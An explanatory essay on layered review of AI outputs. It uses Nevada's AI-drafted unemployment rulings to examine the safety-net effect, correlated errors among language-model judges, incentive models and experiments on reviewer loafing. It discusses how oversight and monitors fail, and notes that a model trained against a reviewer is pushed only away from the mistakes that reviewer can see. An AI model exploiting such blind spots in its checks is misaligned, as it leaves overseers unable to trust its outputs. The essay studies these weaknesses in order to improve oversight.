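# How Layered Review of AI Outputs Affects the Care and Accuracy of First-Stage Decisions

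## What layered review is and how it can change the first decision

In layered review, one person or model makes a decision and another checks it, before or after it takes effect. Appeal courts work this way, as do newspapers with copy editors, breast-screening programmes in which two radiologists read each image, and software teams whose members inspect one another's code. Layered review has also become a common safeguard for AI, now that language models draft letters, medical notes and legal rulings. Besides catching mistakes, which get most of the discussion, the check can change the first decision, because whoever makes it may work differently when a review will follow.

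Nevada's plan for deciding unemployment benefit appeals shows the parts of a layered review. The state built up a backlog of more than 40,000 appeals during the pandemic, according to Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025). The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* described the process in March 2026, when the state's employment agency, the Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation (DETR), was weeks away from introducing a Google-run AI tool to help decide such cases. After someone appeals a benefits decision, a state employee acting as referee holds a hearing where all sides present evidence and testimony. The AI tool would then process the hearing record and documents, check the relevant Nevada laws and regulations, and produce a ruling in about five minutes. The referee would review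 the ruling, which can take another 10 to 30 minutes, and would have to sign it before it takes effect.

Fordham IPLJ's *Speed, Accuracy, and Risk* (2024) says a referee who disagrees with the AI's draft can edit it and attach feedback for the agency to investigate. The agency's own account, Nevada DETR's *Transforming Public Service* (2025), says that referees have "full authority and accountability" for every final decision and that their decisions and feedback will refine the AI.

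In this pipeline the AI tool is the *first stage*, the person or model that makes the initial decision or draft. The referee is the *reviewer*, the person or model that checks the first stage's output. Without AI, a ruling takes anywhere from 10 minutes to several hours, so in the simplest cases a careful review uses up all the time the tool saves. Fordham IPLJ reports that some scholars worry staff might feel pressure to approve the drafts hastily.

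### Who goes first and who checks

In Nevada's scheme, AI drafts a decision and a human referee then checks it. AI can also check human decisions. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* that the US Social Security Administration uses AI to help flag possible errors in disability benefit decisions. The oldest arrangement is for humans to check other humans' decisions. In Colorado, whose unemployment system Magesh and colleagues studied, adjudicators decide who is eligible, and each quarter federal and state quality teams audit a random sample of those decisions. These audits cover only some cases and come after the decision, whereas Nevada's referee must look at every draft before it takes effect.

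In an AI-then-AI arrangement, one model might write a program and another inspect it for bugs. People may be involved only at the end or not at all. *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (2026) uses the label "AI-AI" for autonomous runs without human evaluation along the way. It points out that such runs postpone the work of verification but do not remove it.

Real organisations also mix these forms. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems* (Heydari, 2026) describes a Swedish mammography trial in which AI helped determine whether one or two radiologists would read an examination, and then helped them look for cancers.

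The most basic reason for caution in applying a result from one review arrangement to another is that first stages differ in what can influence them. A human adjudicator usually knows that a check is coming, and has a reputation to protect and limited time. A language model's output depends on its training and the text it receives, so a later reviewer can affect it only if the instructions mention the reviewer, training rewarded answers that got past one, or the developers acted differently because they counted on a check. EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Union's data protection supervisor, warns of the developers' case in particular, in which organisations may give thorough testing a lower priority because they assume human reviewers will catch any errors. The people who tested the model were then the careless ones, perhaps months before it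 handled its first case.

The two stages may also tend to make mistakes on the same cases. These *correlated errors* limit what any second review can achieve. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, summarises work by the political scientist Scott Sagan and describes a DC-10 airliner whose three redundant hydraulic lines all ran through the same part of the fuselage, so one accident cut them all. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) raises the same concern about AI, since copies of one model may repeat one another's mistakes. Two clerks who learned the rules from the same faulty handbook also have this problem, but a manager can hire the next clerk from somewhere else.

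Swapping the positions of a person and an AI model in a chain of review can change the final result, even if neither's effort or ability changes. Any reviewer may correct an error or introduce a new one. *An Economy of AI Agents* describes a model by Zhong (2025) in which a yes-or-no decision passes along a chain of participants. Each participant has a ratio, which is the probability of correcting an existing error divided by the probability of introducing a new one. Participants with higher ratios should come later.

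Finally, reviewers may treat a machine's work differently from a colleague's. Some accept it without question and others reject it on principle, and CNIL (2024), the French data protection authority, warns that either habit can make the results worse than the automated system would have produced alone. One possible remedy is *blinded review*, in which the reviewer forms a view before seeing the first stage's answer. Nevada's referee hears the evidence before the draft exists, so the review is partly blinded, but it would be fully blinded only if the referee reached a conclusion before opening the draft.

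### Four ways the first stage can respond

An engineer who adds a backup pump can usually assume that the main pump will work as before. *Redundant systems influences on performance* (Conte and Jacobs, 1997) contrasts this engineering view of redundancy with a social-psychological one, in which a person's motivation depends on how reliable the other checkers seem. When the first stage can respond to the presence of later review, there are four broad possibilities, and more than one can occur at once.

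Layered review can make first-stage decision-makers less careful because they expect someone else to catch their mistakes. This is the *safety-net effect*. A cook, for example, may stop tasting the soup because the head chef tastes every pot. Economists call this moral hazard, and *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) gives two conditions for it: the action is burdensome to the person who takes it, and others cannot observe it perfectly. Careful reading meets both conditions, since it takes time and a signature may not show whether the signer studied the file or skimmed it. The motive need not be laziness. In *Does the Appeals Process Lower the Occurrence of Legal Errors?*, Chopard, Marion and Roussey (2014) consider a trial judge who cares only that the final verdict is right. If an appeal court will correct many of the errors, the judge can reach the same final quality with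 less effort.

The safety-net effect is closely related to *social loafing*, which is working less hard on a shared task than on the same task alone. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) gives the example of a group project with a single grade, where a student may rationally leave the effort to the others. Shepperd (1993), in *Productivity Loss in Performance Groups*, traces such losses to low motivation: people see no value in contributing, see no link between their contribution and a good outcome, or find contributing too burdensome. The safety-net effect depends more specifically on expecting a later stage to correct mistakes. It should shrink if whoever makes the first decision learns that the reviewer is incompetent, though loafing might well continue.

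The prospect of review can make first-stage decision-makers more careful. Shavell (2006), in *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives*, treats appeals as a threat to adjudicators whose decisions would stray too far from what society wants. In his account, the threat can work even if few appeals take place, because adjudicators who foresee an appeal decide in a way that prevents it. Chopard and colleagues combine this motive with the safety-net motive, which is to take less care because a reviewer can correct mistakes. In their model, a judge may care about both the verdict and the embarrassment of reversal, and the balance between the two determines whether effort rises or falls.

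Layered review can change the first reviewer's *decision threshold*, the amount of evidence they need before choosing one answer over the other. For example, a school nurse who knows that a doctor will visit in the afternoon refers every rash to the doctor, including those she would normally have dealt with herself. Her threshold for referring a rash has dropped, but her *sensitivity*, how well she tells serious rashes from harmless ones regardless of the threshold, may not have changed.

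The distinction matters because a moved threshold can look like carelessness. The nurse now raises more false alarms, and her total number of wrong first decisions may well go up. But if the doctor can easily dismiss a false alarm and never sees the children she doesn't refer, referring more children could reduce the mistakes that remain after the doctor's review. Review that covers only one kind of decision can also move the threshold in a less helpful direction. In the United States, as Chopard and colleagues mention, the rule against double jeopardy stops prosecutors from appealing an acquittal. A judge who simply disliked being reversed could avoid some reversals by acquitting in doubtful cases.

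**Learning from corrections.** Review can raise the skill of the first stage without changing its effort, as when a junior translator sees her editor's marks and stops making the same mistake. This works only if the corrections reach the first stage. Adjudicators learn nothing from an audit whose results stay at headquarters, and a model does not improve from a referee's edits unless someone uses them to retrain it or rewrite its instructions, or supplies them alongside later cases. The first stage can also learn the reviewer's mistakes, such as an editor's wrong idea about commas.

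### First-stage errors and final errors

All four responses concern what happens before correction, so describing a system with review requires two error rates. The *first-stage error rate* is the share of initial decisions that are wrong before any correction. The *final error rate* is the share that are wrong after review, including errors the reviewer introduced.

Suppose the first stage makes 100 decisions and gets 10 wrong. (Nevada's contract with Google would allow about that many, since it required state workers to find the tool's decision correct nine times out of ten.) The reviewer corrects 8 of the 10 errors but also changes 1 of the 90 correct decisions into a wrong one. That leaves 3 wrong decisions, so the first-stage error rate is 10% and the final error rate is 3%.

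In symbols, let *e* be the first-stage error rate, *c* the share of wrong decisions that the reviewer catches and *s* the share of correct decisions that the reviewer spoils. The final error rate is then

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*s*.

With *e* = 0.10, *c* = 0.80 and *s* = 1/90, this gives 0.03.

Suppose the organisation records only the last figure. The table compares the starting point with three hypothetical changes. Counts are rounded to whole decisions.

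| Per 100 decisions | Starting point | Careless first stage, same reviewer | Careless first stage, sharper reviewer | Better first stage, weaker reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong at the first stage | 10 | 20 | 20 | 5 |
| Caught by the reviewer | 8 | 16 | 18 | 3 |
| Correct decisions spoiled | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong at the end | 3 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Decisions the reviewer changed | 9 | 17 | 19 | 4 |

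Three of the four columns end with 3 wrong decisions, although the first stage made 10, 20 and 5 errors. A manager who saw only the final count could not tell these three apart. When first-stage errors double and the reviewer stays the same, the final count rises only from 3 to 5, because the reviewer catches about four fifths of the additional errors. Chance alone could easily change the final count by that much from one batch of 100 to the next.

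Counting the reviewer's changes helps, but the count is ambiguous. A fall from 9 changes to 4 might mean that the first stage has improved, as in the last column. It might equally mean that the first stage still makes 10 errors and a tired reviewer now corrects 3 of them and changes 1 correct decision to a wrong one, which leaves 8 errors.

A rise in changes is also easy to misread. Heydari describes a "measurement trap" in which a system seems to improve against a benchmark only because the benchmark is deteriorating faster. In his example, assisted performance falls from 90 to 85 while unaided human performance falls from 80 to 70, so the apparent benefit of assistance grows from 10 points to 15 even though both scores have dropped. The same thing happens in the table, where review removes a net 7 errors with the original first stage and a net 15 with the careless one. The reviewer is the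 same, but review appears about twice as valuable in the careless case even though more people receive a wrong decision.

To assess the first stage directly, an organisation has to keep the original decisions and have someone judge a sample of them independently of the corrections. EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) lists useful records, including every override of the system and a regular sample of decision logs. It also suggests planting artificial anomalies and measuring how accurately the operators respond. This gives a rough estimate of *c* if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as real ones. The checklist treats frequent intervention as a sign that the system is deficient and should not be in use until its makers have dealt with the risks.

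Someone must also decide what counts as wrong. If the judges of the sample share a misunderstanding with both stages, they will record the resulting errors as correct decisions.

### Over-reliance, diffused responsibility and false assurance

Writers on AI oversight often fail to distinguish three further problems, which concern what someone does with another stage's work, who is responsible for the result, and what people believe about the result afterwards.

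*Over-reliance* is accepting another stage's output without the checking its error rate calls for. It is usually called *automation bias* when that stage is a machine. A referee who signs a draft after a glance is over-relying if one draft in ten is wrong, but may be using time sensibly if only one in a hundred thousand is. Where reviewers accept a system's output mainly because a machine produced it, the EDPS considers the process equivalent to an automated one.

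*Diffused responsibility* means that sharing a task makes each participant feel less answerable for it, or makes outsiders hold each participant less answerable. The developer may think that the referee answers for the ruling, while the referee thinks that the developer answers for the draft. How responsible someone feels can differ from how responsible others hold them. *Don't blame me* (2026) raises the case of an overseer who has so little freedom to act that they become a scapegoat when something goes wrong. Blame then falls mainly on one person, who had little control over the outcome.

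*False assurance* is more confidence in a checked output than the check warrants. The people who have it are often outside the process, such as a claimant, a minister or a manager who hears that a human reviews every case. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, fears that policymakers will "confuse human presence with human judgment". *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications of language models, similarly distinguishes ceremonial review, which amounts to a formal sign-off, from substantive review, in which the reviewer questions the evidence and reasoning.

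Any of these problems can occur without the others. A referee may know that she alone will answer for a ruling and still sign it too fast, which is over-reliance without diffusion of responsibility. Another may study every draft for half an hour and still miss errors because he never learned the relevant part of the law. He has not over-relied on anything, but a claimant who takes his signature as proof that the ruling is correct has false assurance.

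## What models of reliability and incentives predict

If two checks each miss 10% of errors, and a miss by one doesn't change the chance of a miss by the other, both will miss a given error only 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1), a tenth as often as one check alone. This calculation also assumes that each check works as well when there is another as it would alone.

### When two checks beat one

Suppose each check misses a share *m* of errors and the misses have correlation *ρ*, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always coincide. The share of errors that both miss is then

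*m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*).

With *m* at 10%, a correlation of 0.2 between the two checks' misses raises the share of errors that both miss from 1% to 2.8%, and a correlation of 0.5 raises it to 5.5%. At a correlation of 1, the second check catches no errors that the first missed.

Language models' errors can have correlations in this range. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models to judge which of two answers was better and compared their verdicts with trusted labels. Ten judges, built from five freely downloadable models with two prompt styles each, had an average error correlation of 0.21. They provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges, by a standard formula, *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*). Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were much more accurate, at 91–93%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. They made the same error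 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

Using a reviewer model from a different company may not reduce shared errors much. Among the leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested, the average error correlation was 0.42 across companies and 0.40 within Google's Gemini family. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between two different kinds of AI judge. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), however, found more correlation between models from the same developer.

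A weaker model can be a more independent reviewer. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, the correlation between the errors of a leading model and those of a small downloadable one was only 0.07. If the leading model is wrong 8% of the time and the small one 34%, roughly the rates they measured, both are wrong on about 3.6% of cases. Two leading models with a correlation of 0.56 would both be wrong on about 4.8%. However, the small model also disputes about a third of the leading model's correct answers, and someone has to settle those disputes. These figures come from models judging finished answers, so they are only a rough guide to how often a reviewer overlooks a mistake that a similar model made while writing.

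Having two checks may make each one less careful, but the pair can still miss fewer errors than one careful check. If one careful check misses 10% of errors, two independent checks with equal miss rates do worse only if each misses more than about 32% (the square root of 0.1), over three times the original rate. If only the first check's miss rate rises to 32% and the second still misses 10%, 3.2% of errors get past both.

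When two checks tend to miss the same errors, a smaller loss of care can make them worse than one careful check. At a correlation of 0.2, the two together miss more errors than one careful check once each misses more than 25%. At 0.56, the threshold is about 16%, so a modest loss of care could cancel the benefit of the second check.

### What an error costs the first stage

How much care the first stage takes should depend on what it stands to lose. Suppose an error that nobody catches costs the first stage *L*, an error that the reviewer catches costs it *k*, and review catches a share *r* of errors. The average cost of an error to the first stage, or its stake, is

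*S* = (1 − *r*)*L* + *rk*.

Without review, the stake is *L*. Review changes it by *r*(*k* − *L*), so care falls when *k* is below *L* and rises when *k* is above it. A junior lawyer whose supervisor quietly repairs every draft has a *k* near zero. A reporter may have a *k* above *L* if the editor reads out each week's corrections to the whole newsroom and readers rarely complain. Both *k* and *L* include only losses to the person who made the error. An error can therefore be disastrous for a claimant and still have a small *L* if the official who made it never hears of it again.

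In these terms, the judge in Chopard and colleagues' model who cares only about the final verdict has a *k* of zero, and the one who hates being reversed has a high *k*.

To derive error rates from stakes, suppose the probability of an error is *p* = e^(−*a*), where *a* is the effort spent on care. Each additional unit of effort then divides the error rate by about 2.7. The first stage chooses *a* to minimise *a* + *S*e^(−*a*), the sum of its effort and its expected loss from errors. It adds effort until a little more would equal the loss it prevents, which happens when *S*e^(−*a*) = 1. Therefore *p* = 1/*S*, provided *S* is above 1.

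The table uses *L* = 10 and a reviewer who catches 80% of errors and never spoils a correct decision.

| Cost of a caught error, *k* | Stake, *S* | First-stage error rate | Final error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 10 | 10% | 10% |
| 0 | 2 | 50% | 10% |
| 1 | 2.8 | 35.7% | 7.1% |
| 10 | 10 | 10% | 2% |
| 15 | 14 | 7.1% | 1.4% |

These numbers are invented for illustration. In the row for *k* = 0, the first stage makes five times as many errors as it did without review, the reviewer catches four fifths of them, and the public receives the same number of wrong decisions as before.

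In this example, review never raises the final error rate above its starting point of 10%, however small the penalty for a caught error. That result depends on the assumed link between care and accuracy. *Redundancy and Reliability* (Cheng, 2005) derives the general condition for a team whose members all watch for errors and are all punished equally if one gets through. Adding a member always makes the others less careful. Whether the team improves depends on how steeply the effort needed to reduce misses further rises as misses become rarer. People relax a great deal if it rises gently, but only a little if it rises steeply, because a small relaxation then saves a lot of effort. The exponential link in the table is exactly the boundary case, in which the extra member's checking and the others' reduced care cancel out.

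Review can therefore be harmful under a different cost function. Suppose that reducing the error rate to *p* takes 2(1 − √*p*) units of effort, so that even eliminating errors takes finite effort. The best choice is now *p* = 1/*S*². With *L* = 10 and no review, the first stage has a 1% error rate. With the same 80% reviewer and *k* = 0, its error rate rises to 25%, and 5% remains after review, five times the rate without review.

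Under the formula, review can also shift the decision threshold. Suppose an official must approve or refuse, and loses 1 if a wrong approval is caught but 10 if a wrong refusal is caught. With *L* = 10 and *r* = 0.8 for both, the stakes are 2.8 for a wrong approval and 10 for a wrong refusal. An official who used to approve whenever approval was more than 50% likely to be right should now approve whenever that chance exceeds 2.8/12.8, or about 22%. A tennis umpire who finds one type of overturned call more embarrassing than the other would have a similar incentive to shift their threshold.

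The calculation holds *r* fixed, which is generous to the reviewer. Reviewers who come to trust the first stage may look less closely. They may also have less time for each case if submissions multiply, a problem Naito (2026) models in *Flow-by-Flow*.

The formula does not apply directly to a language model, which doesn't tire, lose a bonus or feel embarrassed when corrected, and so has no *L* or *k* while it is working. Something similar can exist during training if the developers adjust the model to score well with a reviewer. Only the errors the reviewer catches then lower the score, so in effect *L* is zero and only *rk* remains. Such training pushes the model away from mistakes its reviewer can see but does not discourage the others. Once a model is in use, *L* and *k* fall on people such as its developers.

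### When more guards mean less security

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts urged the US government to put more guards at nuclear sites. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that this could backfire in three ways. New guards can bring common failures, for instance if one is secretly working with the attackers. They can encourage shirking, as each guard relies on the others. They can also lead to overcompensation, where people take bigger risks because they feel safer.

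Overcompensation differs from shirking, although both follow from trust in a backup. *With safety and security, more can be less* describes operators who become willing to run a machine past the first limit because they know about a second limit detector, though they may watch the dials as closely as ever. In AI review, a manager might similarly give a model harder or more dangerous work because a human will sign off on it. The first-stage error rate would then rise with no loss of care on any single case.

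The same essay mentions NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed in 2004 after reviews involving more than 100 people, apparently because switches had been installed upside down. Its author suspects that the fault survived partly because there were so many reviewers. That may be right, but one crash isn't enough evidence that ten reviewers would have found the fault.

Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, a reply to Sagan, shows that the amount of shirking needed for extra guards to reduce security depends on how the loss of effectiveness is calculated. Sagan's illustration starts with one guard who is 75% effective and subtracts 15 percentage points from every guard's effectiveness for each guard added. Bunn instead multiplies every guard's effectiveness by 0.85 for each guard added. The table gives the chance that at least one guard succeeds, assuming they act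 independently.

| Number of guards | Subtracting 15 points per added guard | Multiplying by 0.85 per added guard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% |

The guard force's effectiveness collapses at six guards under subtraction, but levels off and then declines slowly under multiplication. Bunn finds multiplication more plausible because many facilities employ large guard forces, and their managers evidently don't think that individual effectiveness drops to zero after a handful of guards.

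The second row is the most relevant to two-stage review, and it shows that the additional guard helps under both assumptions. Under Sagan's harsher assumption, the force does worse than a single guard only once it has five guards. His calculation is therefore a better argument against adding a fourth or fifth stage than against adding a second.

Extra people can also make each person more effective. Bunn cites reports that guards at some US plants felt so outgunned that they would probably run from an attack. They might stay and fight if they had enough colleagues to have a chance of winning. A lone reviewer with more drafts than they can check could be in a similar position. Bunn's main complaint is that there was no public data on the strength of any of these effects. He suggested collecting some from the mock attacks that nuclear sites already stage, while allowing for the possibility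 that guards may not shirk when they know they are being tested.

*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulated adding guards to a simple security system. The results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses, including the one about common failures. A simulation can show that a mechanism is coherent, but it provides little evidence about how often real guards behave that way.

Sagan's argument about common failures applies most easily to language models, because these failures require no motive. Shirking and overcompensation require someone who saves effort or takes a chance. In a chain made up only of models, that would usually be the people who built the chain or who decide what work to give it.

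### When the first stage is an AI manufacturer

Obidzinski and Oytana (2025), in *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules*, model a company that makes an AI and a user who reviews its predictions. In the first stage, the company decides how accurate to make the AI, and more accuracy costs it more money. The user, such as a doctor, buys the AI's prediction and decides how hard to think about it. They ask how a court should divide the damages between the company and the user when a wrong decision hurts someone else.

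In this model, the AI predicts whether the world is in a good or a bad state, for example whether a patient has a disease that an aggressive treatment could help. If it predicts the good state, treatment goes ahead unless the doctor's own effort reveals that this patient would gain nothing from it. Treatment causes harm when that prediction is wrong, so the doctor's effort prevents some of that harm, even though she never checks the prediction itself.

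If users judge the AI's accuracy correctly, making them pay all the damages is optimal. The company still loses money when its AI is inaccurate, because users will pay less for it, and the price drops by the amount of the additional damages they expect. Users put in the right amount of thought because they pay for any harm.

The result changes if users overestimate the AI. Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time but a user believes it is right 95% of the time. She thinks errors are half as common as they are, so effort seems half as valuable as it is, and she puts in too little. A given overestimate does more damage when the AI is very good. If the true figure is 94% and she believes 99%, effort seems to be worth only a sixth of its real value.

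Overestimation also distorts the company's choice of how accurate to make the AI. If users' estimates rise faster than the AI's real accuracy, they overpay for improvements and the company builds in more accuracy than is worth its cost. If their estimates rise more slowly, it builds in too little. No division of damages gives the ideal outcome unless perceived and actual accuracy rise at the same pace.

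Obidzinski and Oytana say that moving some of the damages to the company can help, but doesn't always. Users who pay less of the damages have less reason to think. The company, however, gains a reason to hold accuracy down, because a more accurate AI makes users less attentive and the company now pays for some of the results. The lower accuracy may make users so much more attentive that they think harder than before, even though they pay less. So a first stage may choose to be *less* accurate to keep its reviewer alert, which is almost the reverse of the safety-net effect.

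This result depends on several assumptions. The company is a monopolist and can charge users the full value of what they gain from the AI. Both sides can afford to pay damages, whereas a bankrupt user would escape them and weaken the whole chain of incentives. The decision rule is also fixed, so an unfavourable prediction always leads to the safe option. In Nevada, a similar rule would mean that referees could overturn drafts that granted benefits but not drafts that denied them.

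We also can't assume that people overestimate AI. In an online fact-checking experiment, *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* found that people gave AI predictions too little weight, mostly because they were overconfident in their own information. They still put in less effort when the AI was confident. Obidzinski and Oytana's model suggests that users who underestimate an AI and bear all the damages would put in too much effort.

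This model suits language models better than the simple formula does, because the company bears the cost of errors and the AI doesn't have to care about them. De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, study the closely related choice of whether to hold a system's developer or its operator liable for facts the system invents. They conclude that operator liability can be desirable only if it gets operators to monitor the system, and that the best rule may change as the technology develops. Contracts can also attach a financial cost to errors. Saig, Garbuz and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation*, look at organisations that pay AI providers according to performance, and note that expected payments rise when the evaluation is noisy. An unreliable reviewer therefore makes it more expensive to motivate the company behind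 the first stage.

### Paying people to stay vigilant

In a 2025 paper, Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School describe a "human–AI contracting paradox," in which a better AI makes it more expensive to motivate the person who checks its work. Yin, Su and Li prove a more general version in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026).

In a simple model, an AI makes an error with probability *p*, and a worker who makes effort *e* corrects that error with probability *q*(*e*). The finished output is therefore correct with probability 1 − *p*(1 − *q*(*e*)). The employer can't see effort and pays a reward *R* for each correct output. More effort earns the worker more money only if the AI has made an error, so the marginal benefit of effort is *Rpq*′(*e*), which shrinks as *p* shrinks.

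In the simple case where *q*(*e*) = *e* and effort costs *e*²/2, the worker chooses *e* = *Rp*. To get an effort of 0.8, the employer must offer a reward of 8 per correct output if the AI errs 10% of the time, 80 if it errs 1% and 800 if it errs 0.1%. Yin and colleagues prove that under any payment rule linear in accuracy, the expected payment must grow at least in proportion to 1/*p*. Other rules, including bonuses for high overall accuracy, might slow the growth but can't stop it. Random spot checks can't stop it either, because a randomly chosen draft is no more likely than any other to contain an error.

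According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a rational company might respond to this by putting off adopting the better AI, using it without supervision and accepting occasional failures, or deliberately choosing a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged. The article also suggests looking for an AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others, because a supervisor who knows its weak spots can ignore most of its output.

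The paradox is only that keeping a supervisor's effort at a fixed level becomes more expensive as the AI improves. Final errors can still fall even if the supervisor stops checking. In the example above, 2% of outputs are wrong when the AI errs 10% of the time and the supervisor catches 80% of its errors, but only 1% are wrong when the AI errs 1% of the time and nobody catches any. Reduced checking is a serious problem when the remaining errors are catastrophic, or when the public has been promised a human check. In many ordinary jobs, it may be sensible to check a better AI less.

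The proof also requires that pay depend only on whether outputs are correct. Yin and colleagues avoid its conclusion by planting errors. With a known probability, the employer makes the AI give a wrong answer to a question whose answer the employer already knows, and pays a bonus to workers who correct it. If 5% of tasks contain a planted error and each correction earns 16, the worker again chooses an effort of 0.8, and the expected bonus is only 0.64 per task. Neither the effort nor the expected bonus depends on how accurate the AI is on ordinary tasks. The EDPS recommends planted errors as a way to measure reviewers, but they could also motivate reviewers.

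Planting errors fails if workers can recognise the planted ones without reading the rest of the work. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing past errors that someone has already corrected, since these look like the AI's real mistakes. They tested their scheme on survey and protein data, but with simulated workers who followed the assumed effort formula, so we don't yet know whether tired people would respond in the same way.

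The argument about pay doesn't apply if the supervisor is a language model. The operator doesn't have to pay a model a bonus to keep reading drafts when nearly all of them are clean, and can buy the same amount of computation for each one. But if the check rarely finds anything, the operator may still question the expense and switch to a cheaper check.

### When better AI makes the result worse

Qi and Wang (2026) say in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* that a better AI can increase final errors if people overrate it. In their model, workers have limited time and choose between putting more effort into each project and finishing more projects. When workers judge the AI's ability accurately, a more capable AI always improves the combined result. When they overrate it, they reduce their effort too much, and over some range a more capable AI lowers total performance. When they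 underrate it, performance still improves, but more slowly.

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) finds a similar decline without assuming any mistaken beliefs. In its model, a worker can do a task by hand, accept an AI's output, or check the output and redo the task from scratch if they spot an error. Workers differ in how much effort the task takes them by hand and in how good they are at spotting the AI's errors.

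In their illustrative example, the worker succeeds 75% of the time alone and the AI succeeds 65% of the time. Success is worth 14 units more to the worker than failure, so doing the task by hand brings an expected gain of 1.4 units over accepting the AI's output. If the worker is so poor at spotting errors that checking isn't worthwhile, the choice between the two depends on whether the manual work takes more than 1.4 units of effort.

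In one example, doing a task by hand takes a worker 1 unit of effort, and she succeeds 75% of the time. When the AI's success rate rises to 70%, manual work brings her an expected gain of only 0.7 units over using the AI. That no longer covers her effort, so she hands the task over. The AI's improvement therefore lowers the success rate from 75% to 70%. The institution values a success at 26 units more than a failure, so it loses 1.3 units from the additional failures. It recovers only 0.3 units from the worker's saved effort, because the model discounts her effort.

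Improving a worker's ability to check can have the same perverse result. A worker who becomes slightly better at spotting errors may find it worthwhile to switch from doing the work herself to checking AI output, even though she still misses too many errors for the switch to benefit the institution. But workers who are good at checking do better with AI than without it. On this view, AI widens the gap between people who can evaluate work and people who can't.

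The model also predicts sudden changes in behaviour. A worker's benefit from delegating is proportional to how much she delegates, so she does best by delegating everything or nothing, and a small change in her skill or the AI's can switch her from one to the other. When Huang and colleagues add a growing penalty for heavy delegation, the switch becomes gradual but the losses remain. These losses depend on the assumption that the worker and the institution value success and effort differently. If they had the same stakes, access to AI could never leave the institution worse off, because workers could always keep working by hand. This suggests changing the stakes, and Huang and colleagues find that paying workers for checking, where an employer can observe it, reduces the range of cases in which quality falls. A language model in the worker's place would have no effort to save, so whether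 it checked would depend on its instructions and training, and the stakes would belong to the company running it.

Huang and colleagues also show how to estimate the model's quantities from real data, using one clinician's readings of 38 chest X-ray cases. A reading counted as a success only if it matched the experts on all 14 conditions. The clinician alone succeeded on 44.7% of cases, the AI alone on 36.8%, and the clinician with AI on 39.5%. Using AI cut the clinician's time per case by about a third. In the model's terms, the clinician caught about 9% of the AI's errors. The theory would predict this pattern for a weak checker, but the clinician's results with and without AI differed by only two cases, and Huang and colleagues present the exercise as a demonstration of method rather than a test.

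## Experiments on people who know their work will be checked

These models all assume that people adjust their effort to what they expect others to do. The evidence for this began with Maximilien Ringelmann, a French agricultural engineer, who measured how hard people pulled a rope alone and in groups, and published his results in 1913. Larger groups pulled harder in total, but with less force than their members' individual pulls added together. Bertović (2016), in *Human Factors in Non-Destructive Testing (NDT)*, puts the shortfall at 7% for pairs, 15% for groups of three and 51% for groups of eight.

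Ringelmann blamed poor coordination, since people don't all pull at the same moment. *Social Loafing (Ringelmann Effect)*, by Schimmel and Daniel, describes how Ingham and colleagues tested this explanation in 1974. The researchers blindfolded volunteers and led some of them to believe they were pulling in groups of up to five, when nobody else was on the rope. Those volunteers pulled less hard than when they believed they were alone, so some of the loss had to come from lower motivation, which is the original form of social loafing. Bertović adds that the drop in effort stopped growing once the group passed three people. By contrast, Sagan's calculation about guards subtracts another 15 points for each added guard.

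Later experiments found loafing in mental work too. People loaf less when others can tell who contributed what, and when the task matters to them. According to Karau and Williams's *collective effort model* (1993), as in Shepperd's account, people loaf when they doubt that their effort will matter or don't value the result. People may even work harder in a group than alone if they care about the result and expect a partner to do badly. Psychologists call this *social compensation*.

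### Two people watching the same machine

A simulated chemical plant is closer to safety work than rope pulling, which involves no errors to catch. In a 2016 experiment reported in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey had 36 people, nearly all students, do three jobs at once for about 48 minutes. One job was to monitor an automated system that diagnosed the state of reaction chambers and verify each diagnosis by opening two readings. Some people did this alone. Others believed that the person at the next workstation shared the monitoring, that only the team's performance counted, and that an error caught by either partner would count for both.

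People working alone fully checked 112 of the 144 diagnoses on average, while people with a partner fully checked 85. The gap tended to widen as the session went on. People with partners rated their motivation no lower than the others did, so they may not have noticed that they were doing less.

Pairs checked an average of 125 diagnoses, counting any that at least one partner checked, which was not significantly more than the 112 checked by people working alone. If both partners had checked as much as people working alone, and had skipped diagnoses independently, they would have covered about 137 between them. Loafing therefore removed roughly half of the expected gain from adding a second person. The experiment had too few pairs to tell whether the remaining gain was real or due to chance.

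The automation never failed in that experiment, so the researchers could count skipped checks but not missed failures. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reports two experiments that measured both. People who shared the monitoring, and expected only the team's performance to count, made fewer checks and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. Even counting the failures found by either partner, pairs found no more than one person working alone.

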